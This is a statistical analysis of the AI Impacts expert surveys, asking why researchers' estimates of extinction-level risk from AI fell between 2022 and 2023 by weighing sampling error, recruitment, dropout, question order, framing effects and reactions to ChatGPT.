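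The same people answered both kinds of question, but that calculation treats the answers as if they came from separate people. Someone who gives a high probability on one kind is likely to give a high one on the other, so the true standard error is probably smaller and the evidence somewhat stronger.

Answers to the two kinds of question probably changed differently, though the evidence is not overwhelming. This counts against the simplest explanation of the fall, which is that researchers became less worried about an AI catastrophe in general. If they had, they should have given lower answers to the direct questions too.

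### The dispute over 162 answers

When the 2022 results came out, Grace (2022) summarised the answers to the two direct questions as 5 to 10 percent. Many people came to know a simpler version, that half of AI researchers put the risk of human extinction from AI at 10 percent or more. The list of notable citations on AI Impacts' results page for the survey, last updated in May 2023, has ten entries, five of them from *The New York Times*.

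The claim that half of researchers put the risk of extinction from AI at 10 percent or more fits only the answers to the loss-of-control question, and it omits that this question also covered permanent disempowerment. On the general question and the long-run impact question, fewer than half of the 2022 respondents answered 10 percent or more.

Critics objected that the 10 percent figure came from the answers of just 162 of the 738 people who took the survey. Because it was a median, it showed only that at least 81 people had answered 10 percent or more.

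In its FAQ, AI Impacts responds to such complaints by saying that random assignment makes the smaller group "an unbiased sample of the larger population". This is a good answer to the suspicion that the other 576 people saw the question and skipped it, leaving only the most worried. Random assignment does not correct for people who never took the survey or left before reaching the question, but that problem would be the same if every remaining respondent had been asked the question.

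The reply does not address imprecision. An unbiased sampling method has errors that average out to zero over many samples, but the error in any one sample can still be large. If exactly half of all the researchers would have answered 10 percent or more, the share would be between 42 and 58 percent in 19 out of 20 random groups of 162.

The median is even less dependable here. If the true share of researchers giving at least 10 percent was 51 percent, as in the 2023 sample, more than a third of random groups of 162 would have had a median below 10 percent. None of the three questions would then have supported the claim that half of researchers gave at least 10 percent. AI Impacts acknowledged in 2022 that the difference between the two direct medians "could be due to noise".

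Most of the figures in the FAQ are from 2023, when the estimates were much more precise. The margin on the 10 percent share that year was 2.7 points for the general question and 3.8 points for loss of control. Grace accepts that complaints about the survey's size may have been about 2022, and answers that 738 respondents was "also pretty large". But the 10 percent figure comes from only 162 of them. Pooling the two direct questions would raise that number only to 311, and would mix answers about different causes.

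Four times as many people answered the loss-of-control question in 2023 as in 2022, and the median was again 10 percent. A larger group would therefore probably have given a similar median in 2022, unless opinions changed between the surveys and the change happened to cancel out an error in the first sample. The small number of answers in 2022 is a stronger objection to comparing the two years, because more answers in 2023 cannot make the 2022 figures more precise.

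## Who was invited and who answered

Chance is unlikely to explain the lower answers in 2023, but AI Impacts changed whom it invited and how it recruited them. If the 2023 respondents were less worried than the 2022 respondents had been, the mean and the 10 percent share could have fallen without any researcher changing their mind.

### How AI Impacts recruited respondents

In 2022, AI Impacts started with everyone who had published in 2021 at either of two major machine learning conferences, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Another team was surveying the same people, so AI Impacts randomly divided the names between the two projects. It looked for email addresses in papers, other public sources and the records of earlier surveys, and contacted about 4,271 researchers.

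For 2023, AI Impacts kept those two conferences and added four venues: the International Conference on Learning Representations, the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, and two broader AI conferences, AAAI and IJCAI. It no longer had to share the names. Grace and colleagues collected the names of about 21,800 authors who had published in 2022 and found addresses for 20,066 of them.

| | 2022 | 2023 |
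|---|---|---|
| Venues | NeurIPS and ICML | The same two and four others |
| Authors invited | A random half | All with an address |
| People contacted | About 4,271 | 20,066 (18,459 working addresses) |
| Survey open for | More than seven weeks | Two weeks |
| Responded | 738 (17%) | 2,778 (15%) |
| Finished | 536 (73%) | 2,650 (95%) |
| Answered the long-run impact question | 559 (76%) | 2,704 (97%) |

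The 15 percent response rate for 2023 excludes 1,607 addresses that did not work. Including them would lower it to 14 percent. AI Impacts does not specify whether its 2022 figure also excludes such addresses, so the response rate, counted the same way in both years, fell by two to four points.

Both response rates are ordinary for a survey of this kind. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys that found a median rate of 26 percent but predicted only about 10 percent for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people.

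In 2023, before the main survey, AI Impacts tested how payment affected the response rate. It offered $50, or an equal donation to charity, to 1,003 researchers chosen at random, and offered nothing to another 1,003. The response rate was substantially higher in the paid group, so AI Impacts then made the same offer to everyone, including the unpaid group.

AI Impacts doesn't mention payment on its results page for 2022. It may still have paid people that year, since it writes in its FAQ that it has experimented with the amount over the years.

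A difference in payment could matter because $50 attracts people who would not spend 15 minutes answering questions about the future of AI without it. If AI Impacts paid less in 2022, or nothing, that year's respondents may have been more interested in the subject, and perhaps more worried. The 2023 test could have shown whether payment changes the answers, but Grace and colleagues report only that payment raised the response rate.

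In 2022, AI Impacts sent several reminders, and the response rate was 8 to 9 percent before them and about 17 percent after. In 2023, it announced the survey in advance and then sent most people four reminders within a week. Most people had only ten days to answer, which may help explain why the response rate fell.

### What a larger sample changes

Almost five times as many people answered the long-run impact question in 2023 as in 2022. The larger number of responses reduced the margin of error on the 10 percent share from about 4 points to about 2, but did not raise or lower the share.

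In 19 out of 20 random samples of 559 from the 2,704 answers given in 2023, the share would be between about 34 and 42 percent. A survey of that size in 2023 would therefore have given a less precise figure, but almost certainly not one near 48 percent.

Grace and colleagues similarly note that the 2023 HLMI forecast has a narrower confidence interval than the 2022 forecast because more people answered, not because respondents agreed more.

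Enlarging a survey's sample can change the results if it brings in different kinds of people. Adding new venues could do this if their authors worry less about AI. Inviting all the authors at a conference instead of a random half should make no difference, because a random half resembles the whole.

### Were authors from the added venues less worried?

Grace and colleagues report that 58 percent of the 2023 participants had published at NeurIPS or ICML. This is a percentage of all 3,270 people who opened the survey, including 492 who answered nothing, but it is probably similar among those who answered.

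Suppose opinion at the two original conferences had not changed, so that 48 percent of their authors still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10 percent chance. For the whole sample to average 38 percent, the share among everyone else would have to be about 24 percent:

0.58 × 48 + 0.42 × 24 ≈ 38

Researchers from the added venues would then have to be half as likely as the others to give such an answer. The gap could be a little smaller if sampling error raised the 2022 figure. If the true share that year was 44 percent, near the bottom of the margin of error, the share among researchers from the added venues would have to be about 30 percent.

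The same calculation for the mean gives a much less believable result. If NeurIPS and ICML authors still had a mean of 14 percent, the other respondents would need a mean of about 2 percent to bring the whole sample down to 9. But if 24 percent of those other respondents answered at least 10 percent, their answers would add at least 2.4 points to the group's mean. Even allowing for rounding in the published figures, nearly all of that 24 percent would have to have answered exactly 10 percent, and nearly everyone else in the group zero. The added venues therefore cannot realistically explain the whole fall in both figures.

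The added authors could explain part of the fall. They made up 42 percent of the sample, so if their share were 10 points lower than the other authors', that would account for about 4 points of the fall. For example, if 42 percent of NeurIPS and ICML authors and 32 percent of the added authors gave at least a 10 percent chance, the overall share would be 38 percent, and the fall among comparable authors would be 6 points instead of 10.

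Grace and colleagues write that NeurIPS and ICML authors had "very similar opinions to the full sample". Their preprint included the qualifier "where we checked", which the journal version omits. The supporting table compares only forecasts of when AI will reach various milestones. The two groups of authors differed by less than seven months on 35 of the 38 milestones, and by about three months on HLMI.

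This is good evidence that the wider sample did not cause the 13-year shift in the HLMI forecast between the two surveys. It is weaker evidence about extinction, because people who agree on when HLMI will arrive can still disagree about how dangerous it will be. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than other respondents, but both groups gave a median probability of 5 percent to an extremely bad outcome.

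Grace and colleagues did not publish a comparison of the extinction answers by venue. The best test would be to calculate the 2023 mean and 10 percent share for NeurIPS and ICML authors alone, which would require data that identifies each respondent's venue.

### People who left the 2022 survey early

Dropout is a more serious problem for the comparison than the added venues, because it was common in 2022 and rare in 2023. The long-run impact question went to everyone, but 179 of the 738 participants in 2022 did not answer it, compared with 74 of 2,778 in 2023.

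The table shows what the 2022 share would have been among all 738 people, depending on how many of the missing 179 would have answered at least 10 percent.

| Share of the missing 179 who would have answered at least 10 percent | Share among all 738 in 2022 | Fall to 38 percent in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 48% | 48% | 10 points |
| 36% | 45% | 7 points |
| 24% | 42% | 4 points |
| 12% | 39% | 1 point |
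| 7% | 38% | None |

The fall would disappear only if no more than about 12 of the 179, or 7 percent, had been this worried. That share is far lower than in any group for which Grace and colleagues report a similar figure. Even among the 2023 respondents who had thought little about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, 34 percent gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10 percent chance.

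The missing people also seem to have left for reasons that had little to do with extinction. According to Grace and colleagues, more than 90 percent of the people who saw a question answered it. If that was true of the long-run impact question in 2022, at most 621 people saw it, and at least 117 of the missing 179 left before seeing it, so the question cannot be why they left.

Most of the missing 179 had started on other parts of the questionnaire. In 2022, 711 people answered at least one question about when AI would reach a milestone, and at least 152 of the 179 must have been among them. People answered about seven of these questions on average, and each one asks for three numbers, so boredom or lack of time is a likely reason for leaving.

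However, people who find the future of AI dull may also worry about it less. If the people who dropped out were half as worried as the rest, which seems a generous assumption, dropout would account for about 6 of the 10 points. If they were three-quarters as worried, it would account for 3.

Dropout cannot explain the whole fall in the mean. Even if all of the missing 179 had answered zero, the 2022 mean would have been 10.6 percent (14 × 559 / 738), still above the 9 percent of 2023. If, more moderately, their mean had been half that of the others, the 2022 mean would have been 12.3 percent, and about two-thirds of the fall would remain.

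In its FAQ, AI Impacts rejects the suggestion that dropout biased the answers, but its evidence comes from the 2023 survey. It supposes that the least worried 5 percent of respondents left early and that the least worried 5 percent of the remainder skipped the direct extinction questions. The true medians would then fall at the 47.5th percentile of the recorded answers for the long-run impact question and the 45th for the direct questions. The answer at both percentiles is still 5 percent.

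This is a convincing defence of the 2023 medians, but the same test gives a different result for 2022. If the missing 179 were the least worried of the 738, the true median would be at about the 34th percentile of the published answers. A quarter of those answers were zero, so the true median would be above zero but could easily be below 5 percent.

Bias may also come from the 492 people who opened the 2023 survey but answered nothing. AI Impacts notes that they could see at most three pages of questions, and that only the third mentioned extinction. If all of them would have put the chance of extinction at 10 percent or more, the 2023 share would have been about 47 percent, almost the same as in 2022, but there is no reason to expect this of people who left so soon. If they were less worried than the others, the true 2023 share was below 38 percent and the fall since 2022 was larger than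 it appears.

### How much respondents had thought about the issue

The 10 percent share could also have fallen because the 2023 survey reached fewer people who had thought a lot about AI's social impacts. Such people tend to give higher probabilities of disaster.

In Grace and colleagues' 2023 figures, those who had thought a lot and those who had thought little differed by 37 points (71 versus 34 percent). For that difference to produce a 10-point fall, 27 percent of the sample would have had to move from the first group to the second (10 / 37).

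A shift that large is impossible, because only 621 people, or 22 percent of the 2023 respondents, had thought little about the issue. Even if the 2022 sample had contained no such people and 22 points more of those who had thought a lot, the share in 2022 would have been about 46 percent, still 2 points too low. The middle group, who had thought a "moderate amount", would have had to shrink too.

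The 71 percent figure is also doubtful because it conflicts with other results in the same paper. If it is too high, the real gap between the groups is smaller, and changes in the mix of respondents would have even less effect. With a gap of 10 points, for example, replacing every respondent who had thought little would change the share by only about 2 points.

The mix of respondents may even have changed in the opposite direction. Between the two surveys, AI became a subject of public debate and governments began to discuss regulating it, so researchers had more reason to think about its effects. If more of the 2023 respondents had done so, that change alone should have raised the probabilities they gave.

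### People who never responded

In each year, more than four in five of the researchers AI Impacts contacted did not respond. If their views differ from those of the researchers who responded, the results have non-response bias, which neither a large sample nor a low dropout rate removes.

*Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) presented the 2023 results on an online forum. A reader with the username lilly objected that many researchers are not very concerned about AI risk, so they may not have opened the survey, and that they would have answered differently from those who did.

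AI Impacts tried to keep people's views on AI risk from affecting whether they answered the 2023 survey by describing its subject only as "the future of AI progress". People who knew the organisation or followed the links to its past surveys could still have guessed that there would be questions about risk. In 2022 it tried invitations with different logos, including those of the University of Oxford and of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group known for its concern about AI risk. The response rates were similar, which suggests that few people chose whether to answer based on who was asking.

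Some people decline because of their opinions. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, for example, refused to take part. In 2024, AI Impacts provided a link where people who declined could explain why, and two of the 12 who used it mentioned consequences of such research that they wanted to prevent. Twelve replies from tens of thousands of invitations are too few to estimate how common this is.

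A bias that stays the same, though, affects a comparison between years much less than one that changes. Suppose that in both years, researchers who put the risk at 10 percent or more were twice as likely to respond as everyone else. Their true share would then have been about 32 percent in 2022 and 23 percent in 2023. Both published figures would be far too high, but the share would still have fallen by about 8 points.

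The bias would have had to shrink between the surveys to produce the whole fall. For example, if the true share was 38 percent in both years, the fall would appear if about 22 percent of the worried researchers and 14.5 percent of the others responded in 2022, and both groups responded at the same rate in 2023. That difference is not extreme, so response rates alone cannot rule out this explanation.

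The $50 payment is the most plausible reason for such a change, if AI Impacts paid less or nothing in 2022. It could have persuaded people with little interest in the subject to start the survey and finish it. Publicity could have had the opposite effect, because by October 2023 the survey was well known for its extinction figures, which may have attracted worried researchers and put off sceptical ones.

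To see who was missing from the 2023 responses, Grace and colleagues looked up public information on random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. They compared the two groups' gender, region, citations, when they had started a PhD, and whether they worked in industry or academia. People in industry were 61 percent as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women 66 percent as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69 percent as likely to respond as the average person contacted, and people in Asia 84 percent as likely.

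These gaps in who responded would affect the results only if the groups also answered differently, and Grace and colleagues found mostly small differences. The median probability of an extremely bad outcome was the same for respondents in industry and academia. Among researchers with at least 1,000 citations, 59 percent gave such an outcome at least a 5 percent chance, compared with 58 percent of all respondents.

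Women expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad, but only around one in ten of the researchers were women. If women made up 8 percent of respondents and 12 percent of everyone contacted, and the share of women who gave at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction was 20 points lower than the share of men, correcting for women's underrepresentation would lower the overall share by less than 1 point.

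Grace and colleagues compared respondents with non-respondents only on characteristics they could look up, which do not include a researcher's opinion of AI risk. They published no such comparison for 2022, so readers cannot check whether the kinds of people who did not respond changed between the surveys.

AI Impacts also argues against a large bias by pointing to respondents who had thought little about the social impacts of advanced AI. These people are unlikely to have taken part because of strong fears about it, and their median on the direct extinction questions was also 5 percent. This supports the 2023 median but is less useful for explaining the change, because most of the fall in the mean came from people who gave much higher answers.

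The 2016 survey gives some reason to question whether the 2022 sample was typical. Like the 2022 survey, it went to NeurIPS and ICML authors, and their mean probability for an extremely bad outcome was 9 percent, the same as in the wider 2023 sample. Researchers may have become more worried after 2016 and then less worried after 2022, but the figures would look the same if the 2022 survey had attracted an unusual number of worried people. The 2016 result also shows that the mean could be as low as 9 percent without the four venues added in 2023.

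### A check from the direct extinction questions

A less worried group of respondents should have given lower answers to the direct extinction questions as well, whether the group changed because of new venues, payment, dropout or interest in the subject. Anyone who left the 2022 survey early enough to miss the long-run impact question probably missed the direct questions too.

But the direct answers hardly changed. Sampling error could have hidden a real fall of up to about 3.2 points in the average of the two means, or 18 percent of its 2022 value. An 18 percent fall on the long-run impact question would be about 2.5 points, half the 5-point fall observed.

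A change in who answered could therefore plausibly explain up to about half of the fall in the mean. It could explain more only if researchers had actually become more worried between the surveys, hiding the effect of the change in respondents on the direct questions, or if the less worried newcomers differed from the other respondents mainly on the long-run impact question.

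## Question wording and order

A change in respondents cannot explain all of the fall, and the rest may come from something that affected only the long-run impact question. The wording was not the cause, because AI Impacts used the same wording in both years for that question and both repeated direct questions. But on its results page for 2023, AI Impacts reports adding several new questions and changing "the order and flow of the questions".

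### What came before the long-run impact question

The 2022 questionnaire had seven parts. In the version AI Impacts published, respondents first estimated when machines would match humans at all tasks or all jobs. They then answered questions about an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over research and rapidly speed up progress. The question about AI's long-run impact came third. The direct extinction questions were in the sixth part, just before the closing questions about the respondents.

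The direct questions came near the end in 2023, as in 2022, but about half of the respondents, chosen at random, saw a new list of 11 possible harms from AI before the long-run impact question. On this list, 1,345 people rated how much concern each harm deserved over the next thirty years. Grace and colleagues report that 86 percent chose "substantial" or "extreme" concern for the spread of false information, and 71 percent for worsening economic inequality. AI Impacts notes in its FAQ that these respondents considered everyday risks before the survey had mentioned extinction.

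The list could have lowered the risk estimates that followed. A respondent who has just thought about deepfakes and inequality may picture a bad future as more of those problems, and choose "on balance bad" over "extremely bad". The list could also have raised the estimates, because it included engineered viruses and a catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with the wrong goals.

A drop in the share of respondents who answered questions about an intelligence explosion may have mattered as much. In 2022, at least 386 of the 738 respondents (52 percent) answered one directly before the question about long-run impact. In 2023, only about 880 of 2,778 (32 percent) answered one anywhere in the survey. Some of these questions ask how soon machines might become "vastly better than humans at all professions". A smaller share of respondents in 2023 had therefore just considered that idea when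 they judged the long-run impact of HLMI.

Both changes could have affected answers to the long-run impact question while barely affecting answers to the direct questions, which came several pages later. The results fit this pattern, so question order is a more promising explanation than most, though it remains an untested possibility.

A random half of respondents saw the list of harms, so its effect is easy to test by comparing the two halves' answers about the long run in the public 2023 data. Grace and colleagues do not report this comparison in either version of their paper.

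The test would be precise enough to show whether the list caused the fall. With about 1,350 people in each half, the standard error of the difference in the 10 percent share is about 1.9 points. If the list caused the entire fall, the share would be about 48 percent among people who did not see it and about 28 percent among those who did, for an average of 38 percent. That gap of 20 points would be more than ten standard errors. A gap of 10 points would account for about half of the fall, and no gap would rule out the list as a cause. The test would not measure any effect of the intelligence explosion questions.

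### Could respondents skip the question in 2022?

In the 2023 survey, respondents could skip every question except the one on long-run impact. The published 2022 questionnaire does not mark any question as compulsory or optional.

People may have been able to skip the question in 2022, though the number of answers is only weak evidence for this. If they could not skip it, all 536 people who finished the survey must have answered it. Then only 23 of the 559 people who answered would have left during the four remaining parts, while 179 people would have left before or at the question. It seems more likely that some of those 179 skipped the question and carried on.

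When a question is compulsory, people who have no opinion on the subject or no patience for it must also answer. When dividing 100 percent among the outcomes, they might put most of it on "more or less neutral", and the mean for that outcome did rise by 3 percentage points in 2023.

This effect cannot be very large. More than 90 percent of the people who saw each question answered it, so at most 62 people skipped this one in 2022. Even if all 62 would have given "extremely bad" less than 10 percent, the 2022 share would have been 43 percent instead of 48, and half of the fall would remain. If they were half as likely as the others to give it at least 10 percent, the share would have been about 46 percent. Anyone who skipped the question is also among the 179 missing people already considered as a source of bias, so adding this effect to that of dropout would count them twice.

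### The 100-year question

The 655 people who received the 100-year question in 2023 gave a median answer of 5 percent and a mean of 14.4 percent, and 41 percent of them answered at least 10 percent. The general question, which had no time limit, had the same median but a mean of 16.2 percent, and 47 percent of answers to it were at least 10 percent.

The time limit therefore seems to have lowered the answers, as it should. The 6-point difference in the share is about 2.5 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in 90. The difference in means is weaker evidence, at 1.8 points with a standard error of 1.1.

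The mean estimate with the time limit is almost nine-tenths of the mean without it. Taken at face value, these answers imply that researchers expected most of the danger to fall within a century. This fits their forecast in the same survey of a 50% chance that HLMI would arrive by 2047.

### Comparing answers to different questions

Four questions have similar answers, so it is easy to compare a 2022 figure with the wrong 2023 figure. The figures in each row of this table are correct, but the apparent change between them is misleading.

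| Mismatched comparison | 2022 | 2023 | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median: loss of control, then general question | 10% | 5% | Halved |
| Median: general question, then loss of control | 5% | 10% | Doubled |
| 10 percent share: long-run impact, then loss of control | 48% | 51% | Rose by 3 points |
| Mean: all answers to direct questions combined | 18.2% | 16.6% | Fell by 1.6 points |

The best-known figure from 2022 was the 10 percent median for loss of control. The 2023 headlines were about a 5 percent chance that AI could wipe out humanity, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Anyone who followed the news could easily have concluded that researchers' estimate had halved in a year, although neither direct median had changed.

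The combined mean of the direct questions uses every answer, but it also depends on the mix of questions, which changed between the surveys. In 2022, 52 percent of the combined answers were about loss of control, the question with the highest mean. In 2023, only 25 percent were, and another 25 percent came from the new 100-year question, which had the lowest mean. With the 2022 mix, the combined 2023 mean would have been 17.9 percent, so only about 0.3 points of the 1.6-point drop reflects lower answers to the same questions.

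The 10 percent share has the same problem. In 2023 it was about 48 percent for the two repeated questions together. Including the 100-year question lowers it to 46.5 percent, even though nobody's opinion changed.

Comparisons with other surveys are harder to interpret because more things can differ at once. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how the audience at a Harvard University event answered an adapted version of the general extinction question. Before the event, their mean answer was 50.5 percent, about three times the 16.2 percent among AI researchers in 2023. The paper gives four likely reasons for the difference: the audience had chosen to attend, the question had an added parenthesis with the word "unimpeded", people picked a range instead of writing a number, and more than two years of AI progress separated the surveys. The two results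 can't show how much each of these contributed.

### Why loss of control scored higher

The question about loss of control is narrower than the general question, but its mean answer was higher in both years, by 4.8 percentage points in 2022 and 3.2 in 2023.

Chance alone could explain the 2022 gap, which has a standard error of 2.7 points. It is a less likely explanation for the 2023 gap, which has a standard error of 1.2 points. Averaging the two, with more weight on the more precise one, gives a gap of about 3.5 points. Chance would produce a gap that large less than one time in 500. The difference is probably real, but much smaller than the medians of 5 and 10 percent suggest. In 2023, the 10 percent shares differed by only 4 points.

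One explanation is that people can find a specific story easier to believe than a general statement that includes it. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called this error the conjunction fallacy in 1983. For example, people may rate a flood that kills a thousand people as less likely than an earthquake that causes such a flood. Respondents can picture "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" more easily than "future AI advances" because it includes a cause, and the wording may remind them of a danger they would not have thought of themselves.

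Some respondents may also have read the question as taking humans' inability to control AI as given. It asks for the probability of "human inability to control future advanced AI systems causing human extinction", or a similar loss of power, and a quick reader could estimate only how likely that inability is to end in disaster. That probability can reasonably be higher than the answer to the general question, without any fallacy.

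In 2023, naming a cause in the question raised the mean answer by 3.2 points, while adding a time limit seems to have lowered it by 1.8 points. Each difference is smaller than the 5-point fall on the long-run impact question. But if one survey asked the loss-of-control question and the next asked the 100-year question instead, the two effects would combine and could create or hide a change of about 5 points.

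### Dividing 100 percent among five outcomes

The long-run impact question also differs from the direct questions in format, because it asks respondents to divide 100 percent among five outcomes. People who do this tend to start from equal shares, here 20 percent each, and adjust too little. Most respondents gave "extremely bad" well under 20 percent, so this bias would raise their answers. For example, someone who thinks the risk is 5 percent would answer 8 percent if the bias moved their answer a fifth of the way towards 20.

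The pull towards 20 percent cannot have been strong for everyone, since a quarter of respondents in 2022 gave "extremely bad" a probability of zero. It also doesn't explain why the direct questions had higher means. The pull should have raised the mean for "extremely bad", but in 2023 that mean was about 7 points below the mean for the general extinction question.

The format also has an opposite effect. Each point given to extinction has to come from some other outcome, so respondents must consider ordinary futures too, whereas a direct question asks only about the catastrophe. This may explain part of the gap in 2023, but the gap was much smaller in 2022 with the same format, so the format alone cannot explain why the gap grew.

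### How much framing can matter

A framing effect is a change in answers caused by how a question is presented rather than by its content. Forecasts of when AI will reach various milestones show that these effects can be large even among AI researchers.

In 2023, AI Impacts asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. It asked some respondents how likely HLMI was within a given number of years, and others how many years it would take to reach a given probability. Grace and colleagues report that the first group's answers implied an even chance of HLMI in 34 years, and the second group's in 17. Asking about occupations instead of tasks made an even larger difference. The forecast for HLMI was 2047, but the forecast for machines that can do every occupation was 2116. Grace and colleagues cannot fully explain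 this gap. They suggest that respondents to the occupations question may have been influenced by first thinking about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, in which case the gap is partly an effect of question order.

In 2023, AI Impacts added an example about biased AI systems to a question on safety research, but only for half of the people who were asked it. The two groups' answers did not differ significantly.

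The most extreme result comes from a 2023 study outside the AI Impacts surveys, in which Ezra Karger and colleagues found that college graduates' estimates of extinction risk from AI differed by a factor of almost a million depending on how they were asked. A millionfold reduction would turn 5 percent into 1 in 20 million. People gave far lower estimates when they saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X".

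In its FAQ, AI Impacts gives several reasons to doubt that its figures depend so heavily on question wording. Someone who means 0.0001 percent and wants to write a whole number would choose 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents answered 10 or 50 percent, and it would be strange if they also meant tiny probabilities. AI Impacts knows of only one study that has found such a large effect, and even if others confirmed it, the lower answers would not necessarily be better.

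It also argues that if examples of rare events permanently lowered people's estimates, those who had thought more about AI risk should give lower estimates, since they would already have seen such examples. Instead, their estimates are similar or somewhat higher. This is the weakest of the replies because worried people have more reason to think about the subject, as Grace and colleagues acknowledge in their paper.

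The replies make it unlikely that a typical answer of 5 percent really means one in millions, but they do not show that respondents would give the same answer if asked differently. More important for comparing the two years, neither questionnaire gave respondents examples of rare events before the extinction questions.

### Do the questions presuppose danger?

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 survey after reading its questions. He objected in Scientific American that many of them were written from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some required respondents to assume that HLMI will exist, which not every researcher accepts, and he argued that almost any answer to these could support an alarming conclusion. The survey also did not ask respondents to justify their estimates,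 and Dietterich doubted that most of them had carefully analysed the risks.

Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He complained that it invites speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen, and so distracts from more urgent problems. Grace replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should cover this.

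Dietterich is right about the assumption in the long-run impact question. But that assumption is probably not what makes the figures alarming, because the direct questions omit it and had higher means. More detail about how extinction would happen, as van Erven wanted, might not have lowered the answers, because the loss-of-control question specifies a cause and had the highest mean.

Both criticisms cast more doubt on the level of the answers than on the change between surveys. If the wording added 5 points to everyone's answer in both years, the mean without that effect would still have fallen by 5 points. If the wording doubled every answer, the true means would be 7 and 4.5 percent, so the fall would be smaller in points but the same in proportion.

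A bias in both surveys could produce a fall by itself only if it weakened. This is possible, since the gap between the forecasts for all tasks and all occupations shrank from 104 years in 2022 to 69 in 2023, although the 2022 figure for occupations comes from only 202 answers. Perhaps more researchers had firm views by 2023, so the example of "human extinction" influenced them less. But the direct questions mention extinction even more prominently, so a weaker effect should have lowered those answers too.

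## Whether the fall was a response to ChatGPT

The sample and the order of the questions may explain much of the fall. If part of it was real, some researchers came to think an extremely bad outcome less likely between the summer of 2022 and October 2023. ChatGPT is the obvious candidate, because it came out between the two surveys and changed the public debate about AI. But reassured researchers would have answered most of the other questions differently.

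### Fourteen months of news

In their preprint, Grace and colleagues list the main events between the surveys. OpenAI released ChatGPT and then a more capable model, GPT-4. Google released Bard, Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine Bing, and Anthropic released the first two versions of Claude. These systems might have alarmed researchers because they could do more than many people had expected, or reassured them because they mostly did what users asked.

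The public warnings of 2023 are more likely to have pushed answers up. In March, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology, published an open letter asking labs to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In May, leading AI researchers and the heads of several labs signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". In the journal paper, Grace and colleagues also cite government moves to regulate AI, but one of their examples, the US executive order on AI, came too late to affect the answers. President Biden signed it on 30 October 2023, six days after the survey closed.

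Two surveys 14 months apart can show only the net effect of everything that happened between them. The mean would have fallen by the same 5 points whether ChatGPT lowered it by 8 and the warnings raised it by 3, or ChatGPT lowered it by 5 and the warnings had no effect. The answers could also have fallen in the autumn of 2022, before ChatGPT was released.

AI Impacts did not ask respondents whether they had changed their minds, or why. In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger thezvi wanted future surveys to include a question about this.

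### Forecasts of what AI will be able to do

Researchers do seem to have reacted to the new systems when they forecast AI's abilities. Between the two surveys, the year by which they gave HLMI a 50 percent chance of arriving moved from 2060 to 2047. For what AI Impacts calls the full automation of labour, when machines can do every occupation, it moved from 2164 to 2116. Grace and colleagues tested both changes among the respondents who had estimated how many years it would take to reach a given probability. Chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one they found about one time in 10,000 for HLMI and one time in 200 for full automation.

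Some of the largest changes were for work that language models do. In the same tests, the forecast for writing a bestselling novel or story came 6 years closer, and the forecast for automating the job of AI researcher came 22 years closer. Forecasts for folding laundry and driving trucks barely moved. But researchers also expected a robot to win a 5-kilometre race about 3.5 years sooner, and their forecast for proving publishable theorems stayed the same. Still, the answers are roughly what people would give after a year of using chatbots.

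An earlier date for HLMI does not by itself make it safer or more dangerous. The long-run impact question assumes that HLMI will exist, so becoming more confident of that shouldn't affect the answers either. But someone who expects HLMI sooner may worry that there is less time to make it safe, or may picture it as a better version of ChatGPT and find that less frightening than an unknown machine.

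Forecasts of when HLMI will arrive and concern about its effects also did not move together between 2016 and 2022. The forecast date moved only one year earlier, from 2061 to 2060, while the mean probability of an extremely bad outcome rose by 5 percentage points.

### What reassured researchers would have answered

If researchers had become less worried about advanced AI, they should also have seen less need for safety research, taken arguments about AI's dangers less seriously, and been more likely to blame other people's fears on misunderstanding. AI Impacts asked about all three in both years.

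| Answer | 2022 | 2023 | Expected change if reassured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society should prioritise AI safety research more | 69% | 70% | Fall |
| Russell's problem is "among the most important" in the field | 21% | 13% | Fall |
| Russell's problem is "very important" | 37% | 41% | Unclear |
| Russell's problem is harder or much harder than others in AI | 57% | 57% | Fall |
| Concerns about AI are largely or almost entirely due to misunderstanding | 59% | 55% | Rise |

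Support for safety research hardly changed. The 2022 figure is 69 percent on the results page and 68 percent in the journal paper. Only 263 people answered this question in 2022, compared with 1,329 in 2023, so the margin of error on the change is about 6 points. The surveys could have missed a real fall of up to 5 points, but probably not a large one.

The question's wording makes this steady support somewhat stronger evidence against the idea that researchers had been reassured. AI Impacts asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research "relative to how much it is currently prioritized". AI safety was getting far more attention by October 2023 than in the summer of 2022, so a researcher who wanted the same total effort in both years would have had more reason to answer "about the same" in 2023. However, the question's examples of safety research include making algorithms easier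 to interpret and studying policy, which people can support without fearing extinction.

The second and third rows of the table concern an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Russell argues that a highly capable system pursuing the goal its designers gave it may completely sacrifice something people care about if the goal leaves that thing out. He compares this to the story of King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold: "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want".

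The share who called this problem "among the most important" fell by 8 percentage points, the only clear change in the direction we would expect if researchers had been reassured. thezvi found the fall puzzling and wondered if it was noise, which seems unlikely. If about as many people answered this question as answered the one on safety research, the fall is about three times its standard error, and a fall that large would happen by chance less than once in 300 times.

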